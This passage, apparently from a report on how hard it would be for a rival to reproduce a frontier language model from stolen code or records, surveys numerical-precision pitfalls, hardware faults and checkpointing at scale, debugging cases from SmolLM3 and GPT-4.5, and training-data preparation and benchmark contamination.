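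Errors that push the same way at every step do not average out, even if they look negligible in a test of one component. *Every FLOP Counts* describes such a case at Ant Group, whose Ling team trained its models on five types of accelerator. Before moving the training software to a new platform, the engineers checked that the basic operations gave consistent results there, but the loss still converged differently. They then compared the two platforms module by module, first in the forward pass and then in the gradients. They found differences in how the software split layers across chips, faulty communication operations, and errors in the gradients of the router, which sends each token to a few of the model's many expert sub-networks. After the repairs, Ling-Plus scored 82.3% on one kind of accelerator and 82.5% on another in a general-knowledge exam.

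Some of those faults were ordinary bugs, not rounding errors, but they produced the same symptom, and the team noticed the problem only because it had a correct loss curve to compare against. A rival that stole the run records would have such a curve. With the code and a few of the original chips, it could also reproduce the values inside each layer and find where its own version differed. A rival with only the specification might never learn that its loss was too high.

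### Sampling and training in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs. One, built for speed, samples the model's answers, and the other calculates gradients from them. Both load the same weights, but they round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The learning rule assumes that the answers came from the training program's probabilities, and the differences multiply along an answer. If the training program gave every token a probability just 0.1% higher, an 8,000-token answer would come out about 3,000 times as likely. (Real errors go both ways and partly cancel.)

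The exact correction weights each answer by

weight = probability in the training program / probability in the sampling program

For long answers, these weights vary so much that learning slows, so engineers cap them or discard answers with extreme weights. Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 is the main cause of the problem and that returning to FP16 nearly removes it. They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems. The model initially solved each problem between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should have brought its accuracy close to 100%.

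With BF16, GRPO, a standard method, peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Correcting token by token delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Correcting whole answers kept training stable, but it was slow and reached only 95%. With FP16 for both training and sampling, a plain method using the exact weights, with at most a cap on them, reached 99%. FP16 also made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Training in BF16 and sampling in FP32 was stable too, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

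An independent measurement supports the diagnosis but suggests a smaller gain. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, reports that switching from BF16 to FP16 cut the gap between the sampling and training programs' log-probabilities from 0.0122 to 0.0016 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's reward turned positive after about 15 steps with FP16 and 30 with BF16, but both versions finished at nearly the same level. Mixture-of-experts models need a further fix, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to one expert during sampling and another during training. Relax therefore records the routing choices made in sampling and reuses them in training.

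Switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code, which a stolen repository would contain, but it also brings back the need for loss scaling. Qi and colleagues warn that very large models might overflow, and they still saw occasional numerical spikes in one of their two frameworks. The size of the mismatch depends on the pair of programs used, so a rival who replaced either one would have to measure it again. The mismatch grew before the collapses in their experiments, so its growth may serve as a warning.

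### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a chip calculates wrongly and reports no error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it usually comes from a defect that shows only at certain temperatures or loads, or after long use. Ma and colleagues report that Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, and that Google estimated it affected Gemini training every week or two.

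Ma and colleagues studied machines with real faults, whereas most earlier work had simulated them. They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's routine checks and 15 that had passed. The checks include a short training run, whose results the provider compares with stored correct values. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. In one experiment they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after each part of a layer, so that no error could spread. In another they overwrote only the weights, after each training step. In the last they let the errors accumulate.

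On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward pass were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that experiment. Errors came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, although the weights drifted apart. Fine-tuning on six question-answering tests mostly gave normal scores, and the answers changed no more than they would if the data were shuffled differently. But on one machine the loss spiked near the end of training for the reading test, and the score fell from 90.8% to zero. The loss on two other machines spiked earlier in the same task and recovered.

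The study ran the whole calculation on one faulty machine, whereas in a large run one bad machine contributes only a small part of the averaged gradient. On the other hand, its pretraining runs were short, and the researchers think longer runs or larger models might have shown spikes in pretraining too. Their monitoring also slowed the chips, which made errors rarer.

Silent computing errors are hard to detect. One classic check adds up the rows of a matrix product in two ways and compares the totals. It flagged frequent errors on only one of the 15 faulty machines, and the researchers concluded that repeating calculations may be the only reliable method. A spare group of chips can redo another group's work at each step and compare gradients. Google used standby machines in a similar way for Gemini.

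Newer methods are designed to repeat less computation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious updates and recomputes only the latest step, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two small models and found that errors in the attention queries and keys caused lasting damage. Protection based on this finding added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

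A rival can copy the code that detects silent errors, and its cloud provider may already run the hardware checks. The original engineers' experience with faulty machines helps less, because the rival's data centre has different machines. Hardware faults still affect how the rival should read stolen logs. A bad chip may have caused some of the loss spikes, and a setting that the team changed in response may have done nothing.

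### DeepSeek-V3's eight-bit arithmetic

Even chips without faults have limits set by their design, and a recipe can depend on those limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips with most of its large matrix multiplications in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the method.

The first difficulty was FP8's limited range. Before converting numbers to FP8, software divides them by a scaling factor so that the largest one fits. Suppose a block contains one outlier of 1,000 and many values of 0.002. Shrinking 1,000 to 448, the E4M3 maximum, also shrinks 0.002 to about 0.0009, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate factor for every 128 values of a token's activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and for every 128 × 128 block of weights, so an outlier affects only the values that share its factor.

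The other difficulty came from the H800 chip, which keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products. In a test with random matrices and 4,096 products in each sum, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code moves the partial sum to another part of the chip after every 128 products and continues adding there in FP32. According to the engineers, 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision without slowing the chip much.

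The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" describes a method for training in FP8 that keeps the embeddings, output layer, router, normalisation steps and attention calculation in BF16 or FP32. The master weights and gradients stay in FP32. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 version.

The engineers tried scaling the activation gradients in 128 × 128 blocks, as they did for the weights, which would have simplified the backward pass. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. The engineers suspect that gradients vary too much between tokens for one scaling factor to serve a whole block. A rival with only the final recipe might try the same simplification, and a short test might not reveal the problem.

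Much of this work was designed around the limits of one generation of chips. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) ask hardware makers for more precise sums and built-in scaling of small groups of numbers, and note that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, already has this scaling. They also explain that they limited each token to experts on at most four machines because the H800 has slower links between chips than the standard version. A rival with newer chips could copy these choices at some loss of speed, but one with another company's chips could not use the low-level FP8 code at all.

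FP8 training was already possible in theory before DeepSeek. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), earlier schemes used at most one scaling factor per row, and DeepSeek's need for custom kernels suggests that these schemes were not stable enough to save money.

### Other accelerators

The clearest evidence that numerical fixes don't carry over comes from Huawei. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1, 8 and 30 billion parameters with three 4-bit formats, keeping the recipe fixed and varying the stabilising methods. One of these methods was stochastic rounding, which has a 30% chance of rounding 0.3 up to 1 and otherwise rounds it down to 0, so that errors cancel on average.

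| 4-bit format | Stabilising methods in this result | Final loss above the full-precision baseline | Effect of stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiF4 (Huawei) | None | 1.55% | Harmful |
| MXFP4 | Three | 1.79% | Necessary |
| NVFP4 (Nvidia) | A scaling factor for each whole matrix | 2.00% | Insufficient alone |

Huawei's researchers were testing Huawei's own format. No Ascend chip yet computes in any of the three formats, so they simulated them exactly on top of BF16. The last column matters more than the small gaps in final loss, because an engineer who copied stochastic rounding from an MXFP4 recipe into a HiF4 run would make the run worse.

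Immature software causes other faults, many of them easy to notice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes early problems with Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model whose developers used Nvidia's B200 chip soon after it became available. The compiler did not yet support the chip's software, and the attention code raised errors. Faults that leave a program running with wrong results are more dangerous. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) covers two large models on 16 Huawei Ascend chips. To get correct answers, engineers had to apply twelve patches to the source code and switch off several speed features. They were only serving finished models, and training would also have needed gradients and an optimizer.

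Foreman's team trained models on Argonne's supercomputer Aurora, which has Intel chips. The team completed 2-billion-parameter runs and had 20-billion-parameter ones under way, but an 80-billion-parameter model failed with three different optimizers, at steps 5, 9 and 14. The gradient became infinite one step before the loss did. The last of these attempts used about 6,100 node-hours (a node-hour is one server running for one hour). Foreman attributes the failures to the BF16 number format at that model's width and lists a long warm-up and gradient clipping as the fix. The diagnosis is uncertain, since those remedies also help with ordinary instability.

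On the original chips and software, a rival can copy the formats and exceptions without understanding them. On other chips, the list of exceptions still shows where to look first. DeepSeek protected the output layer, the attention calculation and the router, and other teams had trouble in the same places. The rival would have to find the right intervals, scaling groups and rounding rules by experiment, but many of those experiments need little compute. DeepSeek's failed variant used about 2% of the final run's tokens on a model a fortieth of the size. A failure like Aurora's at 80 billion parameters is harder to catch in small experiments, because the smaller models had trained normally.

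## Hardware failures and bugs in distributed training code

When one chip stops working, it usually stops every other chip in the training run too, and at around 100,000 chips this happens about three times an hour. A working recipe therefore has to include software that restarts the run. A chip can also miscalculate and spoil the run without anyone noticing. Bugs in the code that divides a model among the chips can let a run continue for days while the model learns less than it should.

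### Why one failed chip stops the rest

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built to train models on more than 10,000 chips. The system combines the three usual ways of dividing the work. Two of these are data parallelism, which splits the batch between copies of the model, and pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips. The software feeds the batch through the pipeline in small pieces so that the later chips don't sit idle.

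Tensor parallelism splits a single operation across several chips. A matrix with 8,000 columns might sit on eight chips with 1,000 columns each, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. This takes so much communication that engineers prefer to keep each group of chips inside one server.

One failed chip can stall an entire training run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, tested a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips. They split each operation 8 ways and the layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of the model (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). If one chip fails in such a run, the seven chips that share its operations can't finish their layers. The other 120 chips in that copy run out of work, and the other 127 copies wait at the end of the step for a gradient that never arrives.

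In a synchronous run, all the copies finish each step together. If one fails, the healthy copies could in principle carry on without its gradient. But Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the usual communication software fixes the list of participants at the start. Ordinary recovery therefore means stopping every chip, replacing the faulty server, reconnecting everything and loading the last checkpoint. The run loses whatever it had computed since that checkpoint was saved.

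### Failure rates at Meta and ByteDance

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. Meta planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, whereas Meta's staff had often restarted the older OPT-175B by hand. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training.

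ByteDance had similar results at about the same time. Jiang and colleagues describe a run of several weeks that restarted more than 100 times, with software finding and fixing over 90% of the faults. Detecting a failure and testing the servers took less than 10 minutes on average, and the run then took up to 15 minutes to recover its lost progress. In 2025, Wan and colleagues reported up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips.

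The newest figures, from Salpekar and colleagues, cover a recurring job on about 32,000 chips and tests on about 98,000.

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, reported in 2024 | Over 10,000 | Over 100 in several weeks | Over 90% |
| Llama 3 405B, reported in 2024 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Meta, reported in 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 95–97% |
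| Meta, reported in 2026 | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | 44% with a full stop, 80% with newer recovery software |

Meta seems to have made its servers more reliable. If each server held eight chips, Llama 3 had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, against 2.3 now. But a rival can't predict its own failure rate by scaling someone else's by the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta job on 1,024 chips that failed every 7.9 hours on average, while Llama 3 used sixteen times as many chips and was interrupted only about three times as often. Scaling can also give too low a rate. At 100,000 chips, Meta's rate on the 32,000-chip job would imply a failure about every 50 minutes, but Meta estimates one every 18 minutes.

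The causes of failure also change. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), failures of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI training, caused 30.1% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, and faults in the chips' fast memory caused 17.2%. In Meta's newer job, faulty GPU calculation caused only 7.4%, because engineers had addressed particular kinds of failure and quickly removed defective chips. Memory faults were now the largest cause, at 22.9%. Devices attached to the server's internal data connections were second, at 18%, after causing almost no trouble in the previous version of the job. Some of those failures were due to a firmware bug that locked disks into read-only mode. The two sets of categories may not match exactly, but a stolen log of failures would probably be out of date.

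### The cost of saving and restarting

Saving a checkpoint interrupts training, so engineers have to decide how often to do it. If each save pauses the run for a time s, the run saves at intervals of T, and failures come every M on average, then

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent on saving. The second is repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and wipes out T/2 of training. Saving less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

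T = √(2 × s × M)

Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, so M is about 186 minutes. The save times in the first two rows below are illustrative. The last two rows use pauses that Wan and colleagues measured in their 16,384-chip test, first with widely used open-source software and then with ByteDance's own.

| Pause for each save | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
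| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 23% |
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 13 seconds | 9 minutes | 5% |
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% |

Over 54 days, the five-minute pause would waste more than 12 days, and the one-minute pause would waste between 5 and 6 days. These figures exclude restarts, and a 10-minute restart after every failure would waste another 5% of the run. Meta spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it must have paused for less than a minute per save or not at all.

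Much of the saving comes from copying in two stages. In ByteDance's earlier system, each chip first copied its data into the server's ordinary memory, which took a few seconds. Training then resumed while a background program wrote the copy to permanent storage. The newer system does even the first stage when the connections are idle, and keeps backups on other servers that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

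Summaries of methods rarely describe how a team handles hardware failures and bugs in distributed training code, although this can raise or lower the cost of a run by a fifth. A rival with the full model specification but without good recovery software could budget correctly for the training itself and still run out of time.

At 100,000 chips, saving checkpoints faster is no longer enough, because restarts also take too long. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting all the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement server could take up to five minutes unless one was on standby, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A full restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that can leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

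When a chip fails, Meta's method restarts only the copy of the model that contains it. Training uses 10 to 20 copies, each on thousands of chips, and the other copies continue without the failed one. When the failed copy returns, it fetches the latest parameters from a healthy copy while the others calculate the next step, and it contributes a gradient of zero to that step. All the copies then apply the same total gradient and end up identical. In the 98,000-chip test, this cut the stall after each failure to 3 minutes and raised effective time to 80%. The run writes to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes. That is longer than the average time between failures, but it works because the healthy copies hold everything the returning copy needs.

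This kind of recovery also affects learning, because a step with a missing copy uses less data. In tests on 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found no significant loss of quality, but training varied more from step to step. Using a square-root rule to adjust the learning rate for the missing data reduced this variation. They extrapolated from those tests to 100,000 chips, so the evidence at that size is indirect.

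### Faults that only slow the run

A slow chip can be harder to find than one that has failed. Jiang and colleagues noticed that identical runs reached different speeds, although each chip seemed normal when tested individually. They added timers to the training code and mapped how long each server took. About 0.5% of the servers were much slower than the rest. Since every chip waits for the slowest, a run's speed depended on whether the scheduler assigned it any of those servers. After the engineers removed them, peak speed became consistent between runs.

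Another problem, which was harder to diagnose, was that runs slowed down over time even though computation time per step and network speed stayed the same. The engineers inferred that some chips were starting the last exchange of gradients late. In a small test with two chips per group, first one chip fell behind and then the other, by a growing margin. They traced this to the forward pass, where the program cleared unused memory at irregular moments and some operations from PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, took varying amounts of time. Changing or removing that code largely fixed the slowdown.

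A rival with the repaired code would benefit without understanding any of this. The list of slow servers would be useless to it, but the timers and the mapping tool would help it make its own list.

### SmolLM3's launch

Hugging Face, a company that develops and distributes open models, has published the fullest account of what can go wrong in the first days of a training run. Its training playbook describes SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 11 trillion tokens of text, using 384 chips for nearly a month. The team had trained several models before and had tested the new design and data mixture in runs of 100 billion tokens.

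Training speed fell sharply within hours of the launch. The team's monitoring showed that the biggest drop coincided with delays in reading from disk. The full dataset was 24 terabytes, far larger than the subsets used in the tests, and other teams were using the same storage. The storage system had begun moving parts of the dataset to a slower, remote store during training. The engineers copied the data to disks inside each server instead. A replacement server then needed 1.5 hours to copy the data from a healthy one, so they kept a spare server with the dataset already loaded.

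The smaller drops in speed continued. The engineers still suspected hardware, but ruled it out when they could reproduce the drops on any single server. The only remaining difference from the tests was the planned length of the run. When they cut the planned steps from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops shrank. The cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. It built one index that grew with the number of steps and used up more and more shared memory. The team had switched to this loader for SmolLM3 and had never used it for a large run. They went back to the loader from their previous model.

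The loss then looked noisier than before, and the engineers recognised the pattern from a bug they had seen a few years earlier. The replacement loader read the pieces of each document in order, without shuffling them, so a single long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the pieces on each server before training, which took about an hour. Remembering the earlier bug was probably the quickest way to find the cause, but a newcomer could still have found it by comparing the two loaders.

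The relaunched run went smoothly for two days. But at about one trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model was scoring worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point. Its scores were rising, but too slowly. The loss was falling and its curve looked normal, so the team noticed the gap only because it had kept intermediate checkpoints of the older model.

The engineers had tested each change to the design and the data, so they mainly suspected the training software. The older model fit on one chip, but SmolLM3 had to be split across two with tensor parallelism. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new design, with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it was consistently worse.

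The bug was in the random numbers that set the starting weights. The software gave both chips the same seed, and a random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. If the first chip drew 0.3 and −1.1 for its part of a matrix, the second drew the same values for its own part, so the two parts started out as near-duplicates. The model could still learn, but less efficiently than with independent weights. The fix, about two lines of code, adds the chip's position in its group to the seed. The small test runs had also used tensor parallelism, so they all had the bug, and comparing them with one another could not reveal it.

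The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted from zero. The failed run had used about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, so even the people who wrote the recipe did not succeed on their first attempt. A thief who copied the repository on launch day would get the bug, but a copy made a week later would include the fix. A written specification would probably read the same on both days, because it would give the distribution of the starting weights and not the seed on each chip. A rival who wrote its own software from the specification could therefore make the same mistake. If it also had the run records, it could compare its scores with the original model's at each stage and see much sooner that its copy was falling behind.

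### A rare crash at OpenAI

OpenAI staff described a similar search after the company released GPT-4.5 in 2025. Lockwood's *gpt 4.5* quotes a recorded conversation about the training run between Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, and two colleagues. A crash had been happening once every hundred or every thousand steps. Tootoonchian called it "very easy to dismiss", but the team kept looking for the cause.

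Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the same conversation, also describes how the search ended. The engineers voted on which of several suspects was the most likely cause, and the true cause received the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple PyTorch summation function, in a part of the code that most users never reach. OpenAI reached it because it used its own code for most operations but fell back on PyTorch's in unusual cases. Once an engineer found the faulty line, a single fix removed several bugs that had seemed unrelated because their symptoms differed.

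Anyone with OpenAI's repository after that date would have the repair, and could train for months without knowing that the problem had existed. The judgement needed to decide whether to pursue such a rare fault is harder to pass on. A member of the team guessed that when something in a run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Someone else in the conversation compared interpreting the signals to reading tea leaves. This judgement matters most to people who are changing the software, though, and a rival who left it alone would have fewer such decisions to make.

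Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked how many people it would take to train GPT-4 again. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, put it at five to ten, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He pointed out that the company had already retrained a model of GPT-4's standard, GPT-4o, with much of its newer software. The original effort had taken hundreds of people. (Windows Central applies that figure to GPT-4, and Deciphr AI's notes apply it to GPT-4.5.)

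Paino's estimate suggests that most of the work on a new model goes into finding out what to do and building the software to do it, and a leaked repository would contain the results of much of that work. But his figure of five to ten people was an offhand guess about OpenAI employees using OpenAI's software on OpenAI's clusters, so it is weak evidence of how many outsiders would be needed. GPT-4.5 was hard to train even for OpenAI, whose know-how from GPT-4, a model ten times smaller, was not enough. Tootoonchian said that his team could not have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4, because GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any one cluster offered.

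### Code that depends on its cluster

Recovery software is harder to reuse than a learning rate because it relies on the systems around it. ByteDance's recovery software depends on a particular file system and a customised version of Kubernetes, a program that manages clusters. Meta's uses the company's private cloud and communication software. A thief who copied only the training repository might get code that calls dozens of services the thief doesn't have. Competent engineers could replace those services, but nobody would have tested the replacements at full scale.

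Even with complete files, much of the trouble comes from the setup they run in. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and found that the main difficulties were with the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. The study covers open-source models generally, and running a finished model is much easier than training one, so its proportions may not carry over to a frontier training run.

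*From Detection to Recovery* gives more direct evidence from Solar Open, which trained on 63 servers. Storage became a bottleneck at about 60 servers, which earlier tests on two to four servers could not have predicted. Five organisations worked on the project, and its report argues that no single team's monitoring would have been enough to find the cause. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a run. The project's staff needed to know which three, though this would be of no use to anyone else.

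One network problem had a fix that a rival could only partly copy. Jiang and colleagues sometimes saw a network connection drop out for a few seconds and come back. With the default time limit, the communication software gave up before the connection returned, so they set a longer one, which a rival could copy from the configuration. The underlying cause was poor signal quality in the cards, cables and switches. They reduced the dropouts by checking those parts more strictly, and a rival would have to check its own hardware.

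Changes to stolen code would also make failures harder to explain. ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in three months across all its language-model jobs, and 17.3% of them were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Wan and colleagues examined 62 cases of illegal memory access that occurred in one month among the company's largest jobs. Engineers' code had caused 41 of them and the infrastructure had caused 21, but the symptom was the same. ByteDance's system therefore returns to an earlier version of the code to see whether the failure goes away. In two long runs, this method attributed 6.9% and 11.2% of incidents to faulty code. A rival adapting the software to new machines would have no earlier version that had worked on them.

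On the other hand, with the final version of the code and similar chips, the thief could start at the speed the original team reached only late in training. In those two ByteDance runs, engineers kept tuning the code while the model trained. By the end, the chips were doing 1.25 times as much useful calculation per second as at the start in one run, and 1.58 times as much in the other.

A rival can do some of the adaptation before its cluster is ready. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that imitates a 100,000-chip run on ordinary processors by skipping the calculations and keeping the logic around them. With it, they found that the copies of the model would take 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and they cut this to 0.7 seconds. The step also took 0.7 seconds on the real cluster when it arrived. The tool cannot find bugs in code that runs on the GPUs.

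Staff can restart a smaller training run by hand when it fails. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on a new cluster, where hardware faults were the most common cause of interruptions. Staff had to resubmit the job by hand after every failure, though they note that standard scheduling software can queue the next one automatically. They still completed models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, after 36 and 49 days of effective training. Manual restarts would not be workable at 100,000 chips, where a failure comes every 18 minutes.

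OpenAI's staff said that failure rates are high early in a run on a new generation of hardware and fall considerably as engineers learn what goes wrong. The original engineers would face these early failures too if they moved to the rival's data centre. They would fix them faster because they know where to look, but some of that experience is easy to write down. For instance, when one of ByteDance's runs hangs, the waiting servers log what they were doing and a frozen server logs nothing, so the engineers look for the server with no log entry.

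## Mistakes and hidden choices in training data

A mistake in the training text rarely stops a run the way a broken chip usually does. The loss keeps falling, and the model turns out somewhat worse than it should, or bad at one subject. A written recipe may also describe the text only as a list of sources and percentages, which leaves out many of the decisions engineers made in turning raw web pages into training text.

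*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of those decisions. It describes open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The institute has released the training data and much of the code used to prepare it.

### From web pages to a corpus

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table follows the pages through the pipeline.

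| Step | Web pages left | A detail that a short summary might omit |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 104 snapshots of the archive | 252.6 billion | The cut-off date |
| Filter by web address, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion | The list of blocked websites |
| Delete exact copies | 12.8 billion | The text extraction tool, which affects whether two pages count as identical |
| Delete near copies | 9.8 billion | Which copy to keep (the latest) |
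| Delete repeated passages | 9.7 billion | The shortest passage that counts, 500 bytes |
| Select by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | How often to repeat the best text |

At most one page in 80 reached the final mixture. The crawl date matters partly because website owners may block AI crawlers after their text has been collected. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, has an appendix on applying these blocks retroactively. A corpus can also turn out to be too small. Marin trained its 8-billion-parameter model on DCLM, an open web corpus, and was running low on it after about 3.7 trillion tokens.

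Text extraction turns a web page or PDF into plain text and can lose tables and formulas. Marin's engineers noticed that an early version of their model handled Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, worse than Meta's Llama model of the same size. They converted scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites again, this time keeping the structure.

Olmo 3's quality filter is a small model trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and explanations written for beginners, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. So "quality" here means resemblance to the good examples, and a rival would need the filter itself or the same examples to reproduce the filtering.

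Adding high-quality text does not always improve a model. In short tests, Marin's engineers replaced part of the usual web text with sources such as scientific papers and Wikipedia. The model got better at predicting similar text but worse at benchmark tasks. They think this happened because these sources contain few multiple-choice questions and similar formats, which are common on the wider web. The best result came from 70% ordinary text, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Using 30% FLAN and no high-quality text gave worse results than the original mix. The final recipe lists FLAN's share, but a rival who had only the percentages might drop FLAN as a minor ingredient.

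A recipe that says only to remove duplicates would also leave out several choices that the Olmo 3 team made. Deleting whole copies of pages does not remove menus and footers that appear on thousands of otherwise different pages, so the team also deleted repeated passages. That left short scraps of text between the deleted parts, which the team had to remove too. It then deliberately repeated the best text several times, because this worked better than using each page once. In one example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all.

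### Benchmark questions in the training text

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, and their questions and answers are widely available online. A model that has seen them in training may remember answers instead of working them out. Developers therefore search the training text for benchmark questions and delete what they find.

The Olmo 3 team's tool takes short runs of words at regular intervals from each training document and checks them against the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it counts how many neighbouring runs also match and deletes the document if the count passes a threshold, which the team set by reading many examples. The tool's first version missed one reading test completely because of a preprocessing error, and it mishandled another whose questions are short. The team applied the tool only to the later stages of training because earlier research suggested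 that models memorise most strongly near the end.

In the last stage of its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin accidentally trained its model on the test questions and answers from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The engineers had changed their code to skip the file that contained them, but the run used an older copy of the data that was still on the cluster. The model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K. The leaked answers lacked the calculation marks that the benchmark's standard examples contain. According to the engineers, the model had learned the answers so firmly in one format that it did badly with the other.

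A rival who ran Marin's corrected code from the beginning would have avoided the fault, which was in the stored data, not the repository. The rival's data would also have differed from the original model's.

Contamination also makes it harder to judge whether a first attempt succeeded. Marin found benchmark questions in several of the most widely used open corpora. If such questions raised the original model's score, another team could train an equally good model on cleaner text and still score lower.

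### SmolLM3's mixture tests

Hugging Face has published the data mixture for its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 and the tests behind it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the team ran its main data tests on full-size models, training each on 50 to 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final run.

| Kind of text | What the team tested or knew | Choice for the first stage |
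|---|---|---|
| English web text | Of five ratios between two open corpora, 60/40 and 50/50 gave the best balance | 50/50 |
| Other languages | 12% improved results in those languages without hurting English | 12% |
| Code | 25% clearly hurt three English benchmarks; 10% gave no gain over none on the English tests | 10%, for the sake of coding ability |
| Maths | Only 54 billion tokens were available | 3% |

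The 25% figure came from a 2024 paper by Aryabumi and colleagues, who found that code also helps with reasoning in ordinary language. The SmolLM3 team started from that advice and had to abandon it. The advice may have been right for other models, but every extra token of code replaces a token of something else, and how much that hurts depends on the model and the length of the run.

A larger model can take in more kinds of text at once. According to the playbook, for example, a very small model may struggle with many languages, while a larger one can learn them without getting worse at anything else. The 12% share might therefore be too low for a model a hundred times the size.

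The amount of available text matters too. Maths made up 3% of the 8 trillion tokens in SmolLM3's first stage, or 240 billion tokens, so the model went through the 54 billion available about 4.4 times. A rival who used the same share in a run of 24 trillion tokens would repeat the text about 13 times. Earlier research found that up to four passes do little harm, so the rival would need more maths text or a smaller share.

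The playbook implies that code made up 10% of the first stage, while the announcement, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), gives 12%. The two may count sources such as programming forums differently. The configuration files hold the exact weights, so a rival with the repository could look them up. The announcement also explains that the team saved its best text for the end, so code rose to 15% and then 24% in later stages, and maths to 10% and then 13%.

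Other evidence suggests that mixtures transfer better than these tests imply. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olmo 3's mixture was chosen, which involved training many tiny models on random mixtures, fitting a formula that predicts performance from each data source's share, and picking the mixture with the best prediction. Models with as few as 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did (a rank correlation above 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), though models with 1 million parameters were much less reliable. The Allen Institute used the same mixture for its earlier OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Marin reused the mixture from its 8-billion-parameter model at 32 billion parameters and reports that it mostly transferred.

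These findings may not conflict with Hugging Face's. Chen and colleagues mainly varied 24 topics within one web corpus, and a tiny model may handle extra science pages more easily than extra languages. Using one mixture for four model sizes also doesn't show that it was best for each.

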